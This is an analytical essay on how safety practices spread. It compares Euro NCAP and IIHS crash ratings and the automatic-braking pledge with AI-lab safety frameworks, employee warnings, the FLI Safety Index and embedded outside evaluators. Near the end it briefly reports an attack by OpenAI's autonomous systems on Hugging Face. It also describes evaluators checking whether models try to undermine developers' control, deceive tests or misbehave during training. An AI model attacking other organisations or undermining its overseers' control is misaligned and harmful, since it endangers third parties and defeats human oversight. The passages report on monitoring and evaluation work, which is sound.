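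Carmakers objected that the test was so severe that no car could ever earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 earned four in July. Volvo had designed that car before the ratings existed, so its score refuted the objection but didn't show that ratings improve cars. Other models provide better evidence of that. Rover stopped making the 100 before the end of the year. Renault's Laguna earned the first five-star rating in 2001, and within a few years most new European cars were getting four or five stars.

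When most cars pass, a test no longer helps buyers choose, and the testers have to make it harder. Fiat's Punto earned five stars from Euro NCAP for protecting adults in 2005. Fiat was still selling much the same car in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it zero stars. In *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022), IIHS announced that it was dropping a test of automatic brakes from its award criteria because the results no longer differed enough to distinguish between cars. It added a night-time test with a pedestrian dummy, and most systems did badly on it.

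### Do better ratings mean fewer injuries?

In 2002, the Swedish researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall checked Euro NCAP's scores against collisions between two cars. They compared the occupants of both cars in each collision, which removes many of the differences between accidents. Cars with three or four stars protected people from serious and fatal injuries about 30% better than cars with two stars or no rating. In the United States, IIHS found that drivers of cars it rated good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars it rated poor. Newer cars tend to have higher ratings and to be better in other ways, so the ratings don't account for the whole difference, but the tests clearly measure something that matters on the road.

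Crash tests also show carmakers where they can economise. In 2012 IIHS introduced a small-overlap test, which imitates a crash with a tree or a pole. Only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. The impact misses the main beams that absorb energy in other frontal tests and can push a front wheel back into the driver's footwell. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury models, IIHS rated only two good and one acceptable. The Audi A4 and the Mercedes C-Class were among four rated poor, although cars like these had been doing well in the older frontal test.

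Carmakers soon strengthened their designs, but often only in the parts that IIHS tested. In 2016 the institute crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. IIHS began rating the passenger's side the following year.

Building for the test can help drivers, because a stronger driver's side also saves them in real crashes. But a rating is weak evidence of protection that the testers don't measure, and they have to keep checking for that protection.

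### A voluntary pledge on automatic braking

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras or radar to detect that a car is about to hit something, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In September 2015 ten carmakers agreed with NHTSA and IIHS to make it standard equipment. IIHS (2016) announced that by March 2016 twenty carmakers, which together had more than 99% of the American market, had agreed.

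Each carmaker promised that at least 95% of its cars and light trucks would have automatic emergency braking by the production year starting in September 2022. Cars with manual gearboxes had until 2024, and heavier pickups and vans until 2025. To qualify, a system had to warn the driver and reduce the car's speed by at least 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by at least 5 in both. Every year each carmaker would report how many of its vehicles complied, and NHTSA and IIHS would publish the figures. Few of the pledges that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 were as easy to check.

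Consumer groups wanted a binding rule instead, and Consumer Watchdog and two allies had petitioned NHTSA for one in January 2016. They accused the agency of letting the industry regulate itself. They pointed out that nobody could enforce the pledge and that its tests were easier than those NHTSA was planning for its own ratings. The agency rejected the petition in January 2017. It argued in the Federal Register that new rules often take six to ten years to reach every new car, and that a rule written too early could freeze a technology that was still improving fast. It expected the pledge to make the brakes standard three years sooner than a rule would.

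In the first count, which NHTSA published in 2017, luxury brands were well ahead and several large companies were below 10%. The table covers nine of the twenty carmakers, with figures from NHTSA for 2017 to 2019 and from IIHS for later years. Each year ends in August.

| Share of light vehicles with qualifying brakes (%) | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
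| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Ford | 1 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler (Stellantis from 2021) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
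| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |

All twenty carmakers kept the pledge, as IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reported. Four had reached 95% by 2019, ten by 2020 and fifteen by 2022. The last five, including GM, reached it in the final year.

Part of this would have happened anyway. The equipment was getting cheaper, Mercedes and Tesla had it in nearly every car by the first count, and NHTSA and IIHS were rewarding it in their ratings. The pledge probably mattered most for the slowest companies. GM, Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover each increased the share of their cars with the equipment by about 25 percentage points in the last year, which looks much more like working to a deadline than gradually responding to customers.

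The yearly counts also showed which carmakers were behind. In IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), Consumer Reports, a magazine publisher that helped monitor the pledge, singled out Fiat Chrysler and called on it to explain how it would catch up. Two years later, the share of the company's vehicles with automatic emergency braking had risen from 14% to 96%. The company may already have been planning this increase, since carmakers tend to add such systems when they redesign a model.

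The counts were imperfect because carmakers attested to their own compliance, and a company that had reached 95% could stop reporting. Jaguar Land Rover was counted at zero for 2020 partly because it hadn't reported that its brakes met the standard. Progress was slower on heavier vehicles, which had a later deadline. In 2023 GM had the brakes on 98% of its lighter vehicles and 6% of its heavier ones.

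### The federal rule and the lawsuit

The pledge's tests stopped at 25 miles an hour, but most deaths happen in faster crashes. The pledge also required nothing for pedestrians. In 2019, 6,272 pedestrians died on American roads, compared with 1,798 people in rear-end crashes involving cars and light trucks. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a binding rule.

In 2024, NHTSA issued *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, which gave carmakers until September 2029 to build cars that avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and stop for pedestrians by day and night. NHTSA estimated that the standards would save at least 362 lives a year.

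The rule's preamble also helps to distinguish the effects of ratings from those of a pledge or a law. When electronic stability control and rear-view cameras were covered only by the ratings, about 70% of vehicles had them. About 65% of 2022 models passed the ratings programme's tests for automatic brakes, while about 90% of vehicles built in 2022 had some form of automatic braking under the pledge. The two braking figures aren't directly comparable, because the ratings tests were harder. But they suggest that ratings get a feature into most vehicles while a substantial minority still lack it, and that a pledge with a deadline can get nearly all carmakers to comply if its standard is easy to meet.

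Ratings may also do less for people outside the car, because a stronger passenger compartment protects the buyer, while pedestrian detection mostly protects strangers. NHTSA therefore doubted that carmakers would respond to ratings for pedestrian braking as they had to earlier ones, which was one reason it wanted a law.

The industry fought the rule even though it had kept the pledge. Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main trade group, petitioned NHTSA against the rule, and the agency made only small changes in November 2024. The alliance sued in January 2025. It called the requirements "practically impossible with available technology" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*, 2025). Consumer Reports, which had helped to monitor the pledge, called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing" (*Auto industry group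 sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*).

President Trump took office three days after the alliance sued, and his administration began to review the rule. The court put the case on hold that February, and it was still on hold in April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA makes the proposal final, although NHTSA describes the change as settled in its headline, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

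NHTSA has changed its view of the technology. In 2024 it wrote that many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided collisions at speeds above those in its existing tests. It now reports that 2025 models have trouble doing so consistently at high speed and in poor light. These findings can both be true because a car may pass most runs and fail some, and a legal standard allows much less failure than a research test. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), called the delay unnecessary. It noted that the same government is hurrying to approve driverless cars, which depend on automatic brakes.

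Under the carmakers' pledge, buyers got basic automatic brakes at least six years before any law will require them, twice the head start that NHTSA predicted in 2016. That comparison overstates the pledge's benefit, because NHTSA used the pledge as a reason not to start writing a rule in 2017. A modest rule begun then might have been in force by now and covered the heavier trucks too. It would probably have required little more than the pledge did, since pedestrian detection was much less reliable at the time.

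## Who starts safety practices in the AI industry, and why do others copy them?

Anthropic published the first AI safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind five months after that, though no law required any of them to. The idea, which came largely from a small nonprofit, spread much faster than Volvo's seat belt design, which Volvo gave away but most American carmakers didn't adopt until a law required it. Conference organisers, employees and the head of Meta have since tried to set standards for the AI industry too, with mixed results.

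### The first safety frameworks

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Paul Christiano with much of the idea's content and design. At the time, METR was called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after working on AI safety at OpenAI.

A policy of this kind has five parts. The company names the abilities that would make it unsafe to continue with its current protections, describes those protections, and explains how it will test for early signs of the abilities. It also says whether it will pause if its protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check that it follows the policy. One of METR's examples was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. A company would not deploy this model, even internally, if it couldn't stop users from getting such help. If it couldn't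 protect the weights from theft, it would stop developing models with that ability until its security improved.

METR designed the policy to appeal both to people who expect dangerous models soon, because it should halt development in time, and to people who think the worry is premature, because its conditions for halting may never be met. METR also supplied sample wording for each part, which made the policy easy to copy. But a company gives up little by adopting such a policy, so adoption is weak evidence of what the company will do once a pause becomes expensive.

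Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* a week before METR published the general proposal. The policy describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. In its announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals and said it hoped other companies would draw on the policy. The two organisations had close ties. Christiano had worked at OpenAI with several of Anthropic's founders. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for help with framing, is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

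METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. Imitation partly explains why the practice spread, since the early frameworks share a structure of thresholds, tests and safeguards. But researchers at these companies had been working on the idea together before any of the companies had a framework. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, argued that developers should test for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide what to train and release. Researchers also moved between these employers, although there is no good evidence that any one hire brought the framework to OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

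Governments also pressed companies to act. By September 2023, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had talked about responsible scaling in a speech that METR cited. Her department asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit that November. The week before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was writing a framework. Google DeepMind published its own framework four days before the Seoul summit in May 2024.

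The later adopters followed the summits even more closely. The Seoul signatories had accepted the Paris summit in February 2025 as their deadline, and at least six of the twelve frameworks that METR counted that March, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had appeared in the month of the summit. Meta could have copied Anthropic at any time since 2023, but it seems to have worked to the deadline, as the slowest carmakers did under the automatic braking pledge.

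A shared professional circle, with some government encouragement, probably explains the first three frameworks. A government deadline probably explains most of the rest, although it did not prompt every signatory to act.

Critics worried early on about what other companies would copy. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a 2023 essay, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He disliked the word "responsible" in the name and thought people were confusing Anthropic's actual policy with an ideal one that ARC Evals (now METR) had in mind. His concern was reasonable, because the ideal policy required a company to be ready to pause, while several of the frameworks that followed stated no conditions for halting development.

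METR said that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them to replace regulation. It also foresaw that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A company could continue its work if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other way to prevent that risk, including lobbying hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

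### Conferences and journals

Researchers need to publish, so conference organisers have some power over them. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society. Authors could say that the requirement didn't apply to their work.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed 300 of these statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Some statements described specific consequences, while others were vague. Some recommended precautions, though often for other people to take. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all of that year's papers for *AI Ethics Statements*. Many discussed only benefits. Authors had little incentive to be specific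 or to describe how someone might misuse their work, and Ashurst and colleagues concluded that such a requirement needs clearer guidance and better incentives.

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors use it to report whether they have discussed their work's limitations and possible harms, and to answer questions about code, data and methods. The checklist has lasted, and the conference has since rejected papers submitted without one. It is quicker to complete than a statement and easier to enforce, but an author can answer "no" or "not applicable" to a question about harm and still have the paper accepted. ICML, another large conference, later introduced its own compulsory impact statement. Its template includes a sentence that authors can paste in to say that nothing in particular needs highlighting, which is a clear example of what Meyer and Rowan call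 decoupling.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a more demanding approach, a code of eight principles. One is independent verification, which means that someone other than the original researchers checks a safety claim. Journals, conferences, funders and labs could score research against the code on a three-level scale. In a pilot, Navaie assessed ten AI safety papers. Nine substantively discussed their remaining risks or limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result.

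With zero out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, so Navaie argues that verification cannot be common in the field. The sample is very small, though, and he coded it alone. His measure also makes a low score likely, because other teams usually replicate a finding after its publication, too late for the original paper to cite. A better test would look two or three years later at whether anyone had checked the same ten claims.

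Navaie treats adoption as a coordination problem because a lab that adopts the code alone puts itself at a disadvantage by publishing more slowly. A conference can solve this for the papers it accepts by asking everyone to follow the code. But it can't do this for system cards and the many safety studies that labs publish on their own websites, which are the documents that accompany a release.

### The right to warn

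By early 2024 many employees were worried about safety at their companies. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a US government-commissioned report in which workers at leading labs expressed significant concerns. Few of them spoke publicly, and people leaving OpenAI had a financial reason not to.

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the clause and the company had never used it. Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature. Within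 a week of the first story, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said they would keep their equity.

In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. In July, Anthropic said it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses in some of its past severance agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic later published whistleblowing policies.

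This was probably the clearest success that AI employees have had. They made a specific request, and granting it cost OpenAI almost nothing and didn't delay any models. The company also had no good argument for threatening to take people's earnings. Employees who ask a lab to slow down are asking for much more.

### The resignations of 2026

The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He had moved there from OpenAI in search of a more cautious employer. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a series of posts, Coxon wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had grasped it, but believed they must build the technology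 first because nobody else would do it responsibly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the resignation thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024.

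David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's current safety framework, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Robinson had helped create two of the industry's most widely copied practices, but he no longer thought them sufficient. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and thought AI labs need the rigour of a nuclear plant. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI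 replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his stock would have vested. Giving up the money is good evidence that he believes his forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast right. 爱范儿 quotes online commenters who said that anyone leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they had sold. Their suspicion is reasonable in general but doesn't fit Coxon.

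Neither resignation clearly led to a new safety practice. Leaders who say they agree with a critic but carry on as before give others little reason to change. Amodei's answer does suggest an emerging norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, because he felt he had to explain why Anthropic continues. But his explanation relied on the same belief about competitors that Coxon had described.

Speaking out while still employed also remains risky. In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three researchers who it said had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but argued that the company still needed to say what kind of information justified such a severe step. Without that, other employees can't tell which disclosures would get them fired.

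### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, on 8 October 2026. He argued that safety work inside the labs was not slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. He said he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and asked readers to consider whether they were doing the same.

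Bengio also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who assume the race will happen anyway, so they focus on making their own part of it safe. This reasoning can be sensible for each person but still lead to a result that is bad for all of them. If most staff would prefer a slower pace but each assumes the others will carry on, nobody slows down. When someone resigns publicly, colleagues learn that at least one person had doubts serious enough to act on.

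Bengio acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Robinson, for example, could not have written OpenAI's safety framework from outside. A company can also replace people who leave with people who worry less. The economist Albert Hirschman warned in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality, and who would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave.

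In a small team, as in Granovetter's model, losing the person who would act first can keep everyone else from acting. If the only engineer willing to object alone to a rushed release resigns, colleagues who would have joined in stay silent, even though their opinions haven't changed. The engineer might do more good by objecting in the meeting and resigning later if nobody listens. Threatening to resign is also useful, but only while the engineer still works there.

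The case for staying at an AI company depends a good deal on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his leaving did little direct harm to Anthropic's safety effort, and people in similar jobs who share his fears have a weak case for staying. The case is much stronger for someone who can delay a launch or who decides what the public learns about a model. It is hardest to judge for a safety researcher with no such power, whose work may reduce the danger from a model or may simply help the company release it sooner.

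Bengio has a stake in his advice. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter was partly an effort to recruit for it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work. But he is also offering people somewhere to go, which most earlier appeals to quit did not include. Employees who argue for staying have interests too, since many hold equity that could make them rich.

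Some people with serious doubts have stayed. Hubinger was leading alignment science at Anthropic when he said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. According to Coxon, many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but admit in private that they are afraid.

That is one person's account of private conversations, and outsiders can't check it. But a public statement like Hubinger's could embolden other staff. People are more willing to object when they expect others to join them, and an employee who had assumed that colleagues were comfortable with the next release now has a reason to think otherwise.

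### Zuckerberg's accord

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly conceived and drafted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. He was an unexpected norm entrepreneur, because Meta has received weaker safety grades from the Future of Life Institute than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico of how this happened. Zuckerberg sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, and the idea came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then discussed it with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives before a lunch at the White House. Huang helped win their support. Five people familiar with the meeting described Zuckerberg's role to Politico, and two of them said Huang and government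 officials had also shaped the text. Meta declined to comment, so the account relies on anonymous sources, although two newsrooms reported it separately.

A safety proposal from a company that has resisted a norm may be encouraging, because such companies usually matter more to the norm's spread than those that already follow it. A rival may also trust a proposal from Meta more than one from Anthropic, whose calls for caution can look like an attempt to hold competitors back. If the head of a company with weak grades wants credit for writing the industry's safety standards, he presumably thinks other people expect such standards.

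A less flattering reading is that whoever drafts a standard can make sure their own company already meets it. Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted an accord that "the whole industry could come to", and the result was a single page with no penalties or timetable. He seems to have started from what his fellow executives would sign, whereas METR started from what it thought a dangerous model would require and then looked for a company willing to promise it. Zuckerberg's method can bring in more companies in a week than METR's did in a year, but it is unlikely to commit any of them to something they would rather not do.

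Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Stan notes that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were both at the lunch. Both companies had accepted the White House commitments of 2023 and published safety frameworks, so neither their missing signatures nor Zuckerberg's authorship is good evidence of how much a company does about safety.

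## Does a reputation for safety reward the AI companies that earn it?

Signing a one-page accord with no penalties requires almost nothing of a company, so outsiders learn little from the signature. The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in 1973, when he asked how employers can identify able applicants if everyone claims to be able. He argued that employers can rely on a qualification such as a degree if able people find it much easier to earn than others do. Customers, recruits and regulators who want to know which AI companies are careful similarly need evidence that careful companies can produce much more easily than careless ones.

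### When a signal is believable

Suppose outsiders can't see which labs are careful, but assume that any lab which performs a certain act is. Let B be what a lab gains from that assumption in sales, staff and goodwill. The act separates careful labs from careless ones only if

cost to a careful lab < B < cost to a careless lab

A careful lab then gains from performing the act, while a careless lab would lose. If both labs' costs are below B, both perform the act and outsiders learn nothing. If both costs are above B, neither lab performs it.

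Suppose two labs are deciding whether to pledge to test every model before release, and the benefit B is $40 million. Writing and announcing the pledge costs either lab $1 million. The careful lab was going to run the tests anyway, so it pays nothing more. The careless lab intends to skip some of them and has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost it $100 million in lost business. Its expected cost is 1 + (0.1 × 100), or $11 million, still far below $40 million, so both labs make the pledge.

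Now suppose the act is admitting outside inspectors. Hosting them costs either lab $10 million in staff time and security, and a damaging public finding would cost $200 million. The chance of such a finding is 5% at the careful lab and 60% at the careless one. The expected cost is 10 + (0.05 × 200), or $20 million, for the careful lab and 10 + (0.6 × 200), or $130 million, for the careless one, so only the careful lab admits inspectors.

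These figures are invented, but they show why the terms of an inspection matter more than its price. Both labs pay the same $10 million to host the inspectors, so the fee doesn't distinguish the careful lab from the careless one. Their expected costs differ only because bad news is more likely to get out about the careless lab. If that lab can steer inspectors away from its worst records, or delete what they find, and so cut that risk from 60% to 10%, its expected cost falls to $30 million and it will invite them in too. If B, the value of a good reputation, were only $15 million, even the careful lab would refuse inspection.

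### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year so that outsiders can compare companies. It describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards."

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a 35-question survey of the companies. They organized it under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Seven outside experts, among them the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and could weigh the indicators within an area as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the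 six areas.

The table adds the scores from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition. An A+ is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Score, July 2025 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | D | D- | 0.88 |
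| Alibaba | not graded | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Between December and July, only Meta's grade rose, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Over the full year, the average score of the seven companies graded both times rose from 1.40 to 1.47. A change that small could easily come from new indicators or a new reviewer.

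The grades partly measure openness. The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Better-run companies may be more willing to answer, but answering itself also earns credit and fills gaps in the evidence. xAI had answered before but didn't this time, so some of its drop may come from not answering rather than from worse practices. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful.

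### Whether a grade has changed anything

No company appears to have said publicly that it changed a practice because of its grade. Meta may have changed its safety framework for that reason, since it published a more detailed one and its grade went up. But legal deadlines in the United States and Europe are a simpler explanation. The institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all updated their frameworks as those deadlines approached.

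In July the reviewers gave DeepSeek an F and told it to publish a full safety framework, and in December it published one. The review may have prompted this, but DeepSeek had not answered the institute's survey, and Chinese state guidance had also been encouraging such a step.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest companies weakened earlier commitments while the institute was monitoring them. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause but kept its C+ and first place. Its leaders could reasonably conclude that the grade doesn't depend much on any one promise, however important.

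Unlike a carmaker's engineers, who can work out which design change will earn another star, a lab can't calculate what would raise its grade, because the reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The reviewers' written recommendations to each company help, but nobody can promise a chief executive that following them will turn a C into a B.

### Who might pay for safety

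Business customers have the most money to offer, and a company that builds a model into its products inherits some of the model's failures. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told such buyers that the grades raise questions about how suppliers govern themselves but don't certify how safely a model will perform in use. In July 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business use of language models, by 32% to 25%. Customers rewarding safety could explain that lead, but so could Claude being better at writing code, which was closer to Menlo's own explanation. Buyers may care a good deal about whether a model leaks their data, but they won't necessarily pay extra for a supplier that worries about biological weapons.

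The Pentagon, a very large customer, penalized caution. In July 2025 it gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had posted antisemitic messages. Anthropic had a contract of the same size. It later refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Future of Life Institute records that it forfeited the contract. The refusal is a believable signal of caution, because a careless company would be unlikely to give up such a contract.

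Recruits are the group most likely to reward a safe reputation, because many AI researchers worry about the technology and can choose their employer. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for this reason before giving up on both. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Safety may not be the only reason, since Anthropic was also smaller and growing faster, and its shares were gaining value quickly. Researchers also move for money. Meta hired several of OpenAI's leading researchers that summer with enormous pay packages, when its grade on the index was a D.

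Investors have shown little sign of caring about a company's reputation for safety. In January 2026, a month after receiving a D for safety, xAI raised $20 billion, more than it had asked for. At the time, regulators in several countries were questioning the company about sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok. The company has since joined SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket business. Its current name is SpaceXAI, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

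There is no public evidence that any insurer charges a frontier lab less for being careful. Insurers rewarded anaesthetists who monitored their patients and contractors who injured fewer workers, but they had years of claims to work from. They have very few claims for AI, and none for a catastrophe. The *Financial Times* reported in late 2025 that insurers such as WR Berkley wanted permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best grades, were considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits because they couldn't buy enough cover. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells insurance tied to a safety audit, but mainly for businesses that build or use AI agents.

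The public rewards safety indirectly, through votes, complaints and attention, and its interest can rise suddenly. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), worry about catastrophic risks spread after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which no law required. This is probably the best evidence so far that concern for reputation can change what a lab does, although rivalry also helped, since Sam Altman made OpenAI's promise in response to Anthropic's.

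### Outside assessors inside the labs

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but it can show the material to people the public trusts and let them report what they conclude.

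OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the Goodfire agreement looked like contract work.

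The worked example suggests looking at what each company can keep out of the assessors' reports. On 5 November METR published its first assessment with the new access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers where a redaction had affected those conclusions.

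METR could publish more when it had less access. It based its review of Anthropic's August risk report only on the company's internal version of that report, and Anthropic redacted nothing, though it could have vetoed the whole review. Readers therefore saw all of a shallow inspection, but mostly just the conclusions of a deep one. Some of this is unavoidable because even a careful lab has real secrets, but it leaves readers relying more on METR's word when the inspection is deep.

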